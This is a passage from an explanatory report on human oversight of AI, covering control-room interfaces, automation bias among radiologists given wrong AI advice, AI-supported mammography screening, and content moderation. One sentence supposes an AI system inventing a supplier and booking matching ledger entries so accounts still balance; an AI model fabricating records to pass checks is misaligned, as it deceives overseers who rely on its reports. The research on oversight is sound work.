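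The study had no novices, so we can't tell from it whether skill or display mattered more. But the display mattered even for experienced professionals. Licensed operators missed things on their traditional displays that they noticed on the ecological ones, at least when the problem was outside their procedures.

### The ethylene plant

*ASM Outperforms Traditional Interface* (Chemical Processing, 2006) reports a 2004 experiment in which 21 professional operators at a North American ethylene plant dealt with simulated upsets chosen from past incidents there. Ten operators used a traditional interface with one window on each screen. The other eleven used an interface based on research by the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, a group of companies and universities led by the automation firm Honeywell. This interface showed several levels of detail at once, kept trends of important variables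 in view and reserved colour mainly for things that needed attention.

| | Traditional interface | Consortium's interface |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | 10 | 11 |
| Events detected before the first alarm | 10% | 48% |
| Upsets resolved successfully | 70% | 96% |
| Average time to deal with an upset | 18.1 minutes | 10.6 minutes |

The study used real operators, realistic incidents and detailed simulators, and both groups had several years of experience with their own interface. This avoids a common problem, where people have used the new display for a few hours and the old one for a decade. The operators with the consortium's interface were also more consistent, which matters because a single slow response in a plant can be very expensive.

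But the two groups worked in different units of the site, each with its own interface, so the units, crews and simulators differed along with the displays. Plant experts matched the scenarios, and Chemical Processing describes the groups as equally skilled but doesn't explain how skill was measured. If one unit was easier to run or trained its operators better, some of the difference between the groups would have appeared even with identical screens. Training some operators from each unit on the other's interface would have made the comparison more convincing.

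The detection figures also lack false-alarm rates, so part of the gain could come from operators reporting problems on weaker evidence. This is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, because operators also had a better resolution rate and shorter times, and a lower threshold for reporting problems doesn't usually help people solve them faster.

The article is also promotional. Its author, Jamie Errington, worked for a firm called Human Centered Solutions and presents the results as a case for the consortium's approach. The article includes an estimate that the interface would save the plant about $800,000 a year, based on the results and records of past incidents and their costs. This doesn't make the measurements wrong, but a sponsor with a design to promote makes many small choices about scenarios and scoring that could favor it. Independent researchers would need to repeat the comparison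 before anyone relied on the size of the difference.

### Can students stand in for operators?

Professional operators are scarce and expensive, so much of what researchers know about control-room displays comes from students. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Idaho National Laboratory, a government centre for nuclear research, have both compared students with professional operators on simplified reactor simulators. These comparisons help researchers decide when students are an adequate substitute, but they are less informative about whether skill or the interface limits performance more, because both groups use the same interface.

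A simplified simulator can also underestimate skill. Much of what an experienced operator knows is specific to her plant, such as which pump tends to stick, how a certain gauge behaves in cold weather, and what a colleague probably did on the last shift. A simulator with a handful of components gives her little chance to use this knowledge. Testing her on standard incidents in her own plant's simulator can overestimate her skill, because she may recognise them from training whichever display she uses. To learn how much skill and display each contribute, researchers would need to test experienced and inexperienced people on two displays that both groups had practised with, using faults that were new to everyone. No experiment described here meets all of these conditions.

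Lau and colleagues cite an earlier study by Greg Jamieson in which professional petrochemical operators used an ecological interface in a full-scale simulator. Its results agreed with many of the laboratory findings. Together, the experiments provide reasonable evidence that displays limit even trained people when a fault is unfamiliar. The evidence that skill matters less than displays is much weaker, because researchers have mostly varied skill by comparing students who had taken different courses.

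### Work without a mass balance

Control-room operators have an advantage that many overseers of AI lack. Engineers know the physical laws that govern a plant, so they can design a display on which almost any serious fault will break a visible pattern. Some AI work has similar constraints. Accounts prepared by an AI system must balance, and a hospital rota cannot put one nurse on two wards at the same time. An interface that displayed these constraints could help an overseer notice errors that the interface's designers did not anticipate.

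A student's essay or a legal argument has no equation for a display to show. The display can put the relevant source next to each claim, but the overseer has to know enough to notice when the source doesn't support the claim. Skill probably limits oversight more in such work than it did in DURESS. Where constraints do exist, they expose only the errors that violate them. If an AI system invents a supplier and records matching entries on both sides of the ledger, the accounts will still balance, and the overseer will need some other reason to check whether the supplier exists.

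## Does experience protect medical readers from wrong AI advice?

Judging whether a pale patch on a mammogram is cancer or a fold of normal tissue depends largely on what the reader has learned to see, since there is no mass balance for a display to show. Skill should therefore matter a great deal in reading medical images. Several groups of researchers have tested this by deliberately giving wrong advice to doctors with different levels of experience.

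Radiologists call a person who interprets images a reader. An AI system usually gives the reader its advice as an outline around a suspicious spot, a heatmap, a score or a proposed category. For mammograms, the category comes from BI-RADS, a standard scale on which 1 means normal, 2 benign, 3 probably benign, and 4 and 5 suspected cancer. The reader compares the advice with her own impression and decides. Depending on the software, she sees the advice from the start or only after forming an opinion.

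AI advice can change a medical reader's answer in two ways. It can draw her attention to something she overlooked, so that she looks again and judges for herself, or she can defer to it without seeing anything new. Her skill protects her from wrong advice only when she judges for herself. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists who changed a category after seeing an AI's output gave the two reasons about equally often. Those who changed only their confidence mostly said they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

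In medical papers, "sensitivity" means the hit rate, not d′. "Specificity" means the share of healthy cases that readers correctly clear, which is one minus the false-alarm rate.

### Twelve wrong categories

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong. According to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, the very experienced group had only five readers, who averaged more than 15 years of practice.

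| Share of mammograms rated correctly | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 readers) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |
| Very experienced minus inexperienced | 2.6 | 25.7 | |

The most experienced readers scored about 3 points higher than the beginners when the AI's advice was right and about 26 points higher when it was wrong. Moderately experienced readers scored only 5 points higher than the beginners when the advice was wrong. Even the most experienced readers misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong advice.

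The value of experience therefore depends on how often the AI errs. If e is the share of wrong suggestions, the gap in overall accuracy between the most and least experienced readers is 2.6 + 23.1 × e percentage points. The gap is 9.5 points when 30% of suggestions are wrong, as in the main part of the experiment, and 3.8 points when 5% are wrong. Judging by overall accuracy, a hospital with a good AI system could see little reason to pay for experienced readers, and it would discover their value only when the system started making more errors.

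A simple model helps to show what experience might be doing. Suppose a reader adopts the suggestion outright in a share f of cases. In the rest she uses her own judgement, which is right with probability u. Then

accuracy with correct suggestions = f + (1 − f) × u

accuracy with wrong suggestions = (1 − f) × u

Subtracting the second line from the first gives f, the share of the time readers followed the suggestion. The inexperienced readers' figures imply that they followed it 60% of the time and that their own judgement was right 49% of the time (19.8 ÷ 40.1). For the very experienced readers, the figures are 37% and 72%. The inexperienced readers would have scored 29% on the wrong suggestions if they had matched only the very experienced readers' judgement, and 31% if they had matched only their rate of following suggestions. By this estimate, knowing more and deferring less contributed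 about equally to the very experienced readers' higher score.

These are rough estimates. The model assumes that the mammograms with wrong suggestions were no harder than the others and that people follow advice regardless of how sure they are. Every reading also came with a suggestion, so the experiment didn't measure how well anyone would have done alone.

### False marks and false percentages

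In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine readers look for aneurysms in 20 brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI program and once without. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery, and one that bursts in the brain can kill. Three readers had a year or less of experience with brain imaging, three were qualified radiologists, and three were qualified neuroradiologists. In half of the scans, the program had marked something harmless, such as a loop in a blood vessel.

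Each group of three readers made 30 judgements of these false marks. The inexperienced readers were certain there was no aneurysm in 19 of the 30 without the AI, but in only 7 when they saw its mark. The number fell from 18 to 14 among the moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among the very experienced ones. The inexperienced readers also recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times with the AI, compared with 9 times without it.

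But the program helped the inexperienced readers a lot overall. Their hit rate rose from 69% to 100%, while their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, though a drop that size could be chance in such a small study. They became better at telling aneurysms from healthy vessels (d′ rose from about 1.4 to about 2.5, if we count 100% as 98% to keep d′ finite) and much readier to report one (their criterion fell from +0.2 to −0.8). The experts already found about 95% of the aneurysms, so they had little room to improve, but they read faster, taking 118 seconds per scan instead of 154.

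Some of the deference did not depend on whether the radiologists believed the AI. Two of them said they would feel obliged to follow up an AI's finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it, and more practice at reading scans would not remove that pressure.

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found an even sharper contrast among 20 radiology residents (doctors training as specialists). Ten were in their first three years, and the other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a placement in breast imaging. Each resident read 15 invented case reports, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Every case had one version with a sensible estimate and another with an estimate that was off by 33 to 80 percentage points, and each resident saw only one of the two.

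When the AI's estimate was sensible, the early residents chose the right next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening, in 77.3% of cases, compared with 45.3% when it was wrong. The advanced residents' figures were 90.7% and 89.3%. With more training, they outscored the early residents by 13 points when the advice was right and by 44 when it was wrong. For cancers that the AI rated as low-risk, the early residents' accuracy fell from 92% to 48%.

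The early residents had some doubt about the AI's wrong estimates, but evidently not enough to overrule them. On a five-point scale, their median confidence in the AI's estimate was 4 when it was right and 3 when it was wrong, while the advanced residents' confidence fell from 5 to 1.

Residents with four or five years of training resisted the wrong advice almost completely, while Dratsch and colleagues' readers, with more than 15 years, did not, probably because the residents read text. The report described the findings in words, so a resident who knew the rules could check the percentage against the description. Someone reading a mammogram must first decide what it shows, and the AI's suggestion can influence that decision too. Because the patients were invented and had no biopsy results, the two radiologists who prepared the cases settled the right answers by agreement. The study of residents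 is good evidence that knowledge helps people reject advice that contradicts a written description, but weaker evidence about images.

### When the AI marks nothing

In the aneurysm study, the experts saw false marks from the AI. An expert can examine a marked spot and recognise a harmless loop in a blood vessel, but if the AI misses a cancer, she has no particular spot to check.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of AI error on ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme in the UK, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI and the same 60 six weeks later with a commercial system. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 healthy cases that it had wrongly marked. On the missed cancers, the readers' median hit rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. On the wrongly marked cases,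 specificity rose from 21% to 39%. So the AI apparently misled these experienced readers when it failed to mark a cancer, but not when it wrongly marked a healthy case.

They also moved their eyes less when reading the missed cancers, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. This fits the idea that an unmarked image makes people search less thoroughly, though the difference is tiny.

The readers may instead have become more reluctant to call women back for further tests between rounds. They recalled fewer women in the second round in both sets of cases, and greater reluctance alone would produce the same two changes. Because the AI round always came second, this shift could look like an effect of the AI. Checking whether the hit rate also fell on the 26 cancers the AI had marked correctly would help distinguish the two explanations.

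Some false marks may even have reassured readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on a radiology news site, shows a healthy mammogram on which the AI placed three marks, two with a suspicion score of 35 out of 100 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without the AI, but only two did when they used the AI. A worried reader could easily take a score of 35 to mean that the case was probably fine.

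According to AuntMinnie, the researchers advise companies to make their systems miss fewer cancers, because readers can dismiss false marks. They add that the number of marks should not rise, since cases with four or more marks took 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 for cases with none. This advice suits readers with 14 years' experience, but the inexperienced readers in the aneurysm study did not dismiss false marks, so the best setting for the software probably depends on the reader's experience.

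### Who gains, and who resists

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, seem to contradict this. They analysed how 140 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 patients. The radiologists estimated the probability that a patient had each of 15 conditions, with or without being shown the AI's estimate. The study measured the AI's benefit as the reduction in the average distance between the radiologist's estimate and the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

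When Yu and colleagues divided radiologists at the median benefit from the AI, the upper half improved by 0.47 points on average and the lower half got worse by 0.36. Years of experience did not predict who would gain, and neither did specialising in chest imaging or having used AI tools before. Radiologists who were less accurate without the AI did not reliably gain more from it, and those who were more accurate without it generally remained more accurate with it.

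Yu and colleagues also showed how chance can make AI appear to help weak readers. A radiologist who has an unlucky run of cases without the AI will probably do better on her next readings with or without it, and the improvement can be mistaken for a benefit of the AI. The researchers avoided this error by measuring skill on one set of cases and benefit on another. When they deliberately used the same cases for both, they found a strong but false link between poor unaided performance and benefit from the AI.

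Other researchers have found that less experienced readers gain more from AI. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (Zhao, Packer and colleagues, 2025) pooled studies in which people read cancer scans with and without AI. With AI, the hit rate rose from 62% to 77% among readers with less than five years' experience and from 77% to 85% among those with ten years or more. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* (Glinkowski, Kamiński and Obuchowicz, 2026) reports a similar pattern for broken bones. The statistical trap doesn't explain these results when researchers group readers by years of practice rather than by their scores. However, the confidence intervals in the cancer review are wide, and many of its studies contributed only one reader to an experience group.

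Gaining from AI on average and resisting its errors are different things, and the same person can be good at one and bad at the other. In the simple model above, if the AI is right with probability a, a reader's average gain from using it is

gain = f × (a − u)

Based on estimates from Dratsch and colleagues' data, an AI that is right 95% of the time would improve inexperienced readers' scores by 27 points and very experienced readers' scores by 8 or 9. If the AI were right only 70% of the time, inexperienced readers would still gain 12 points, while very experienced readers would lose a little. In both cases, inexperienced readers would be far more likely to repeat the AI's mistakes. They follow the AI more and have more to learn from it, which is why they both gain more and are misled more often.

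Yu and colleagues' result on experience concerns the average benefit over all of the AI's predictions, most of which were good. The AI was within 20 points of the reference answer in 176,130 assessments, where it improved the radiologists' estimates by 0.7 points on average. In the 371 assessments where it was off by more than 80 points, it made their estimates worse by 16.8 points on average. If experienced radiologists had been immune to those worst errors, their average benefit would have been less than 0.04 points higher, which is too small a difference to detect by comparing averages. Errors between 20 and 80 points also did harm, so immunity to all errors would have raised the average more, but Yu and colleagues analysed experience and the size of the AI's error separately.

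The model predicts that people who are less accurate alone will gain more, but Yu and colleagues did not find this. One possible reason is that their AI improved the average radiologist's estimates by less than a tenth of a point, which left little benefit to distribute. Another is that poor readers may also be poor at deciding when to follow the advice, a factor the model leaves out. Testing each radiologist with an AI tool would be a better way to decide who should have it than going by seniority.

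### Years of practice and numbers of images

Reading volume, the number of images a person interprets in a given period, should be a better measure of practice than years in the job. A radiologist who has read five mammograms a week for 15 years has read about 3,900, while one who has read 50 a week for two years has read about 5,200, and much more recently.

In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) tested 92 radiologists, mostly from Iran and the rest from Europe. Each rated both breasts in 15 mammograms with the help of a supposed AI that was wrong in 8 of its 30 suggestions. The radiologists were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 28% when it was wrong. Neither how often they read mammograms nor how recently they had done so made a significant difference to their errors.

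This is weak evidence against the value of reading more mammograms. More than half of the participants read fewer than ten a week, or about 500 a year, and only 26% read more than 20, so few had very heavy practice. They also took part online, using their own screens instead of their usual equipment. There were hints that the busiest readers did better. For example, those who read more than 50 mammograms a week never rated a case too high when they had not consulted the AI. But Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found this while exploring many paths to a decision, and some such patterns will appear by chance.

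Reading volume is also an imperfect measure of how much a reader has learned. A reader who calls a woman back usually learns whether she had cancer, because a biopsy or another scan follows. If the reader clears her, a missed cancer may not be found for a year or more, and perhaps at another hospital. Readers can therefore go through thousands of images and learn much more about their false alarms than about their misses, which are the errors that become more likely when an AI fails to flag a cancer.

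### Explanations and warnings

If experience protects readers only partly, a better interface might add protection. According to RSNA, Dratsch suggested showing users the systems' confidence levels, teaching them how the systems reach their results, and making them feel accountable for their own decisions. A pilot study by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues tested two other ideas.

The first idea was to explain the AI's suggestions. One group saw only the AI's category, a second could also open a heatmap of suspicious areas, and a third could open both the heatmap and a bar chart of how features such as a lump's shape and edge had supposedly influenced the AI. The second idea was to change people's attitude to AI. Before starting, participants watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, its weaknesses, or both, or watched no video. The radiologists' errors did not differ significantly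 with the explanations or the videos.

The study tested the heatmap fairly, since participants opened it in 83% of the cases in which they could, but not the bar chart, which they looked at for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases. With 92 people divided among seven groups, the study could also have missed a modest benefit, but a large one is unlikely given how far accuracy fell when the suggestions were wrong.

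Heatmaps of this kind are unlikely to help much, because an explanation helps a reader catch an error only if it looks different when the AI is wrong. A red patch over a lump shows that the lump mattered to the AI's assessment, which the reader already knew from the category. She still has to decide whether the lump is dangerous, and the patch would look the same if the AI had misclassified it. In this experiment, a senior radiologist drew the heatmaps by hand, so they also could not reveal a real system's mistakes.

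The videos gave only a general warning that AI can be wrong, which doesn't help readers decide which of the 30 suggestions to doubt. If readers trusted all of them less, they would also reject some good advice. Participants were already rejecting good advice, and 70% of their disagreements with the AI led to a wrong answer.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing makes readers commit to an answer before they see the AI's, in the hope that they will examine the case properly and treat the advice as a second opinion.

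*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 48 physicians listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI was 96% accurate, but its recommendations were right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten cases, the picture of the sound on the screen also came from a different recording, as a further sign of a malfunction. Half of the physicians saw the AI's recommendation before classifying the sound. The others classified the sound first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

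Accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, and making physicians answer before they saw the AI's recommendation did not help overall. In the last block, those who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. That reversal was unexpected and each group had 24 people, so it is not strong evidence that cognitive forcing does harm. But the study showed no sign of the benefit that Schlicker and colleagues had predicted.

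The accuracy of the physicians' first answers did not decline significantly over the four blocks, so the physicians could still hear what was wrong with a heart, even with the mismatched pictures. They then replaced some of their correct answers with the AI's wrong ones. Their ability to judge heart sounds therefore did not limit them in the last block.

Their deference was not foolish, considering what they had been told about the AI. Suppose a physician believes that the AI is right 96% of the time and that she is right 80% of the time, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, one of them must be wrong, and the chance that the AI is right is

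(0.96 × 0.20) ÷ (0.96 × 0.20 + 0.04 × 0.80) = 0.86

She should change her answer. If she knew that the AI's accuracy had fallen to 60%, the same calculation would give 27%, and she should keep her answer. Requiring her to answer first doesn't correct the outdated figure of 96%. It only shows her more clearly how often she disagrees with a system she believes is better than she is. As the AI got worse, the physicians lost confidence in their own first answers sooner than they lost trust in the AI.

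Only 12.5% of them mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the system had become less reliable, and only 37.5% did so when asked directly about changes. Anyone who had fully understood the last block could have scored 100% by reversing every recommendation. Experience did not affect the results, but the sample was poorly suited to testing its effect. Eighteen of the 48 "physicians" were final-year medical students, and only 11 were experienced doctors, most of them not cardiologists.

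A hospital that compared the AI's answers with confirmed diagnoses every week would have noticed the decline much sooner than a doctor working through one case at a time. For this reason, Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers share responsibility for monitoring. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the radiologist Paola Clauser similarly wants each institution to test its mammography AI regularly on cases typical of its own patients. She notes that an update to the AI or to the mammography machine can change performance without experienced readers noticing.

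### Changing the work around the reader

Screening programmes have had more success by changing which images people read and how many people read them. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard double reading or to a new procedure. In the new procedure, the AI first scored each examination from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists also had the AI's advice while reading.

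The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) brings together the results of the trial's three analyses. An interval cancer is one found between two rounds of screening, so a rise in interval cancers would suggest that readers were missing more cancers.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
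| Hit rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The hit rate comes from the first two rows and is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or about 80.5%. Women in the AI group were no more likely to receive a false alarm, so the higher hit rate reflects greater accuracy in telling who has the disease, not just a greater willingness to recall people. The radiologists also had 44% fewer readings to do.

The procedure still has the weakness suggested by Taib and colleagues' experiment. When the AI gives a cancer a low score, only one radiologist reads the mammogram, and she sees the AI's reassuring score. This would not be rare. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that, in Norwegian screening data, the software version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87% of the cancers that screening had found. About one in eight received a lower score. If single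 readers had missed many such cancers, interval cancers should have increased, but they were 12% less common in the AI group, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. So the harm from false reassurance was probably small compared with the benefits of the new procedure, although a modest increase in interval cancers is still possible.

The trial can't show which part of the procedure produced the improvement, because the AI both sorted the examinations and advised the readers. These analyses also didn't compare experienced with inexperienced radiologists. Sánchez adds that none of them measured overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused trouble) or deaths from breast cancer.

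Large non-randomised studies elsewhere have reported similar gains. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, the cancer detection rate in the German PRAIM study of 463,094 women was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, with almost the same recall rate. In Denmark's national programme, the detection rate rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after AI was introduced, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Differences between the groups of women or radiologists could account for some of these gains.

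*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result and the AI served as an independent third reader. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had found anything. The combination performed better than ordinary double reading. Unlike the physicians in the heart-sound trial, a radiologist in this arrangement cannot abandon a correct suspicion during the first reading because the AI has found nothing. The radiologists at the meeting still have to judge the cases that only the AI has flagged, and their experience matters most there because they have to recognise the AI's false marks.

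## What limits reviewers in content moderation and similar queues?

Content moderators decide which posts a platform should leave up, hide or remove. They have no test that can show whether they were right, whereas a biopsy can eventually show whether a radiologist was right about a mammogram. The nearest thing to a right answer is a written policy, which somebody has to interpret.

Judging a single comment can require a lot of context. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) used a model that predicts whether comments are toxic. The model wrongly flagged a comment by a Reddit user who was complaining that a game had banned him for a single word, which another player had baited him into typing. The word is a short form of "Pakistani" that many people consider a slur. The user wrote that he was Pakistani himself and that the word had never offended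 anyone.

Suppose this comment reaches a human moderator. Her screen shows the comment and perhaps what flagged it. She reads any context the screen offers, such as the rest of the thread, and looks for the policy clause that might apply. She has limited time, because the queue is long or her employer has set a target. She then chooses from a fixed set of options, typically leaving the comment up, removing it, or passing it to someone more senior. She can make a mistake for at least four reasons.

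| Cause of error | In this case | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing language or cultural knowledge | She doesn't know the word, or who uses it and how | Someone who knows the community gets it right on the same screen |
| Missing context | She can't see the chat in which the other player baited him | She changes her answer once she sees the chat |
| Ambiguous policy | The rule bans slurs but doesn't cover people who mention one in order to discuss it | Moderators who agree on the facts give different answers until someone rewrites the rule |
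| Disagreement about values | She thinks nobody should write the word, and a colleague thinks Pakistanis may | The disagreement survives all of the above |

Hiring and training can give moderators the knowledge they lack, and a better interface can give them the context or a clearer rule. Neither can settle a disagreement about values, so someone with authority has to choose, and a moderator who would have chosen differently isn't less skilled.

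Knowledge of a community also goes out of date. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that moderation depends on context, time and intention, and that language models are backward-looking because they learned from past usage. A moderator who last followed a community's slang two years ago has a milder version of the same problem.

AI is also changing which posts moderators see. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes language models handling the easy cases and people handling those that involve complex values, cultural context or unclear intent. Moderators' error rates could therefore rise even if their skill stayed the same. Some of the tools it describes point moderators to the relevant clause of the policy, which saves them searching but doesn't help them understand a word in a dialect they can't read.

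The models may not help much with the hard cases either. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), 1,854 American adults and six AI reasoning models judged which of two posts was more likely to break a policy like that of X, formerly Twitter. If people and models struggle with the same posts, as the paper's title suggests, a model's second opinion is least useful on the posts that moderators find hardest.

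### Agreement is not accuracy

When there is no right answer to check reviewers against, measuring how often they agree with each other can make the most accurate reviewer look like the least accurate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 posts contain threats in a regional idiom. Ten moderators who don't know the idiom pass all 1,000, so they agree perfectly but catch none of the threats. An eleventh, who grew up with the idiom, catches 40 and wrongly removes nothing. She agrees with each of the others on only 96% of posts, which gives her the lowest agreement rate of the group.

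Agreement between reviewers is even less informative when they see the same AI advice. Two reviewers who are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, will agree on 68% of yes-or-no questions. If both adopt the answers of an AI that is right 80% of the time, they will agree on every question but still be right only 80% of the time.

Successful appeals are a poor measure of error too. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that platforms in the EU overturned about 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users contested through the platforms' internal procedures. Users choose which decisions to contest, so the 30% figure can't be applied to all decisions. The second reviewer may also have had more context or read the rule differently. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles such disputes, ruled against the platforms in more than three-quarters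 of its decisions, but those rulings include cases that users won because the platform never sent the content, according to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*.

### What platforms have to publish

Article 42 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, applies to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must report how many people work on moderation in each official EU language, what qualifications and linguistic expertise they have, and what training and support they receive. Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces the article.

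The platforms must also publish indicators of accuracy, which the European Commission describes as the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation systems. Platforms don't have to report how often their human moderators are wrong.

Since the second half of 2025, all the reports must follow a common template. The largest platforms have to file by the end of February and the end of August, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*. TikTok's latest report covers the first half of 2026. According to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026), 3,738 people moderated content for the EU, or about one for every 50,000 users. That was 64 more than in the previous half-year but 41% fewer than the 6,354 in October 2024.

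Social Media Today reports that in the second half of 2025, TikTok's automated systems dealt with 93.8% of violating content without human review, and that TikTok confirmed 97.6% of automated decisions as correct. The 97.6% figure excludes violating posts that the systems never acted on, and it doesn't measure the performance of human moderators, who probably had the harder cases.

A platform with no moderators who read Maltese almost certainly has a skill problem in Maltese, but staff numbers and credentials don't measure how well moderators judge posts. Forty moderators with degrees and a month of training might do it well or badly. The fall in TikTok's moderator numbers doesn't show that the remaining moderators are less skilled, or that the company lost the ones it could most easily spare. To measure skill, a platform would have to test moderators in each language on posts with settled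 answers, including harmless ones, and publish both hit rates and false-alarm rates.

The published figures also need checking. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first reports on the new template from eight large platforms, along with 630 million records of individual moderation decisions. All eight platforms had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness. X submitted almost no records for the first 56 days of the period, and half of its records arrived about a month or more after the decision. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. An error this large is a reason for some caution about what platforms report on their moderators' expertise.

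### Letting people decide when to trust the model

Lai and colleagues tested a way for moderators to use an unreliable model without checking every comment. In "conditional delegation", a person writes rules for when to trust the model. If the rule is the word "idiot", the system reports a comment only when it contains "idiot" and the model predicts it is toxic. The usual alternative on Reddit is a manual rule that reports every comment containing the word.

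The researchers asked 240 crowdworkers to write at least ten rules each. Some wrote them without AI. The others could search for a word and see the model's predictions for comments containing it, in some cases with the words behind each prediction highlighted. One group also saw a list of the words the model relied on most. Half of the participants worked on Wikipedia comments similar to the model's training data, and half on Reddit comments, where the model was much less reliable.

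The main measure was precision, the share of reported comments that were toxic. Conditional delegation was more precise than the model alone on both sites, and it beat the manual rules on Wikipedia but not on Reddit. On Reddit, the group with the list of words did worse than people with no AI when the researchers scored each person's rules as a set (p = 0.004).

This seems to have happened because the list gave people bad ideas. It included a common swear word that signals an attack when used on Wikipedia but often appears in friendly comments on Reddit. About 59% of the people who saw the list while working on Reddit comments made the word a rule, while it wasn't among the ten most popular choices of those working without AI. The list helped people write rules faster, but they apparently didn't check its suggestions carefully enough.

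This experiment tested an interface and shows little about skill, because most participants had little or no knowledge of moderation and the researchers didn't compare them with experienced moderators. Precision also doesn't count toxic comments that no rule covers. It is a reasonable measure for volunteers with more reports than they can handle, but less so for a platform trying to find every threat of violence.

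### Arguments instead of a recommendation

Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, studied a related task, in which ordinary users report illegal posts and have to choose which law each post breaks. The 450 participants lived in Germany, and the posts drew on German cases about hate speech, incitement, banned symbols and drug sales. A third of participants had no AI help, a third saw one recommended legal category with a short reason, and the rest saw arguments for and against several categories, with no recommendation. Everyone who had AI help saw one illegal post on which the AI was right and one on which it was wrong.

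| Correct legal category chosen | One recommendation | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| AI wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |

With the arguments, results were about 5 points worse when the AI was right, a difference that could be chance, and 28 points better when it was wrong. If these figures held elsewhere, the arguments would improve results overall whenever the AI was wrong more than about 14% of the time (4.7 ÷ 32.7). They also took longer, with a median of 236 seconds when the AI was right, compared with 204 without them. A moderator with hundreds of posts to review may not be able to spare an extra half minute on each, though a user filing one report can.

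The arguments helped most when the AI's wrong category was close to the right one. When the wrong category was irrelevant, people usually noticed even with a single recommendation. Knowing the law should therefore matter most when the wrong category is close enough to look plausible to a lay person.

People who saw the arguments made better choices, but their written explanations were no better than those of the other groups. When the AI's wrong category was too broad, 92% of them chose a severe action such as removal, compared with 82% of those who saw a recommendation, though this difference could also be due to chance. The researchers excluded people who had reported harmless posts, so the results show how well people chose between laws, not how well they told illegal posts from legal ones.

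### Changing the instructions

The most direct evidence on how to word instructions comes from exam security. People take the Duolingo English Test at home, and universities use the scores for admissions. A detector analyzes the rhythm of their typing for signs that they are copying a text instead of composing one. When it raises an alert, a human proctor watches the recording and upholds or rejects it.

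In *When Machines Mislead*, Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025) attached fake alerts to recordings in which neither the detector nor the proctors had found anything wrong. They mixed 170 of these recordings into the proctors' normal work in early 2025 and another 170 that July, without telling the proctors. The test-takers already had their certified results, so the experiment couldn't harm them.

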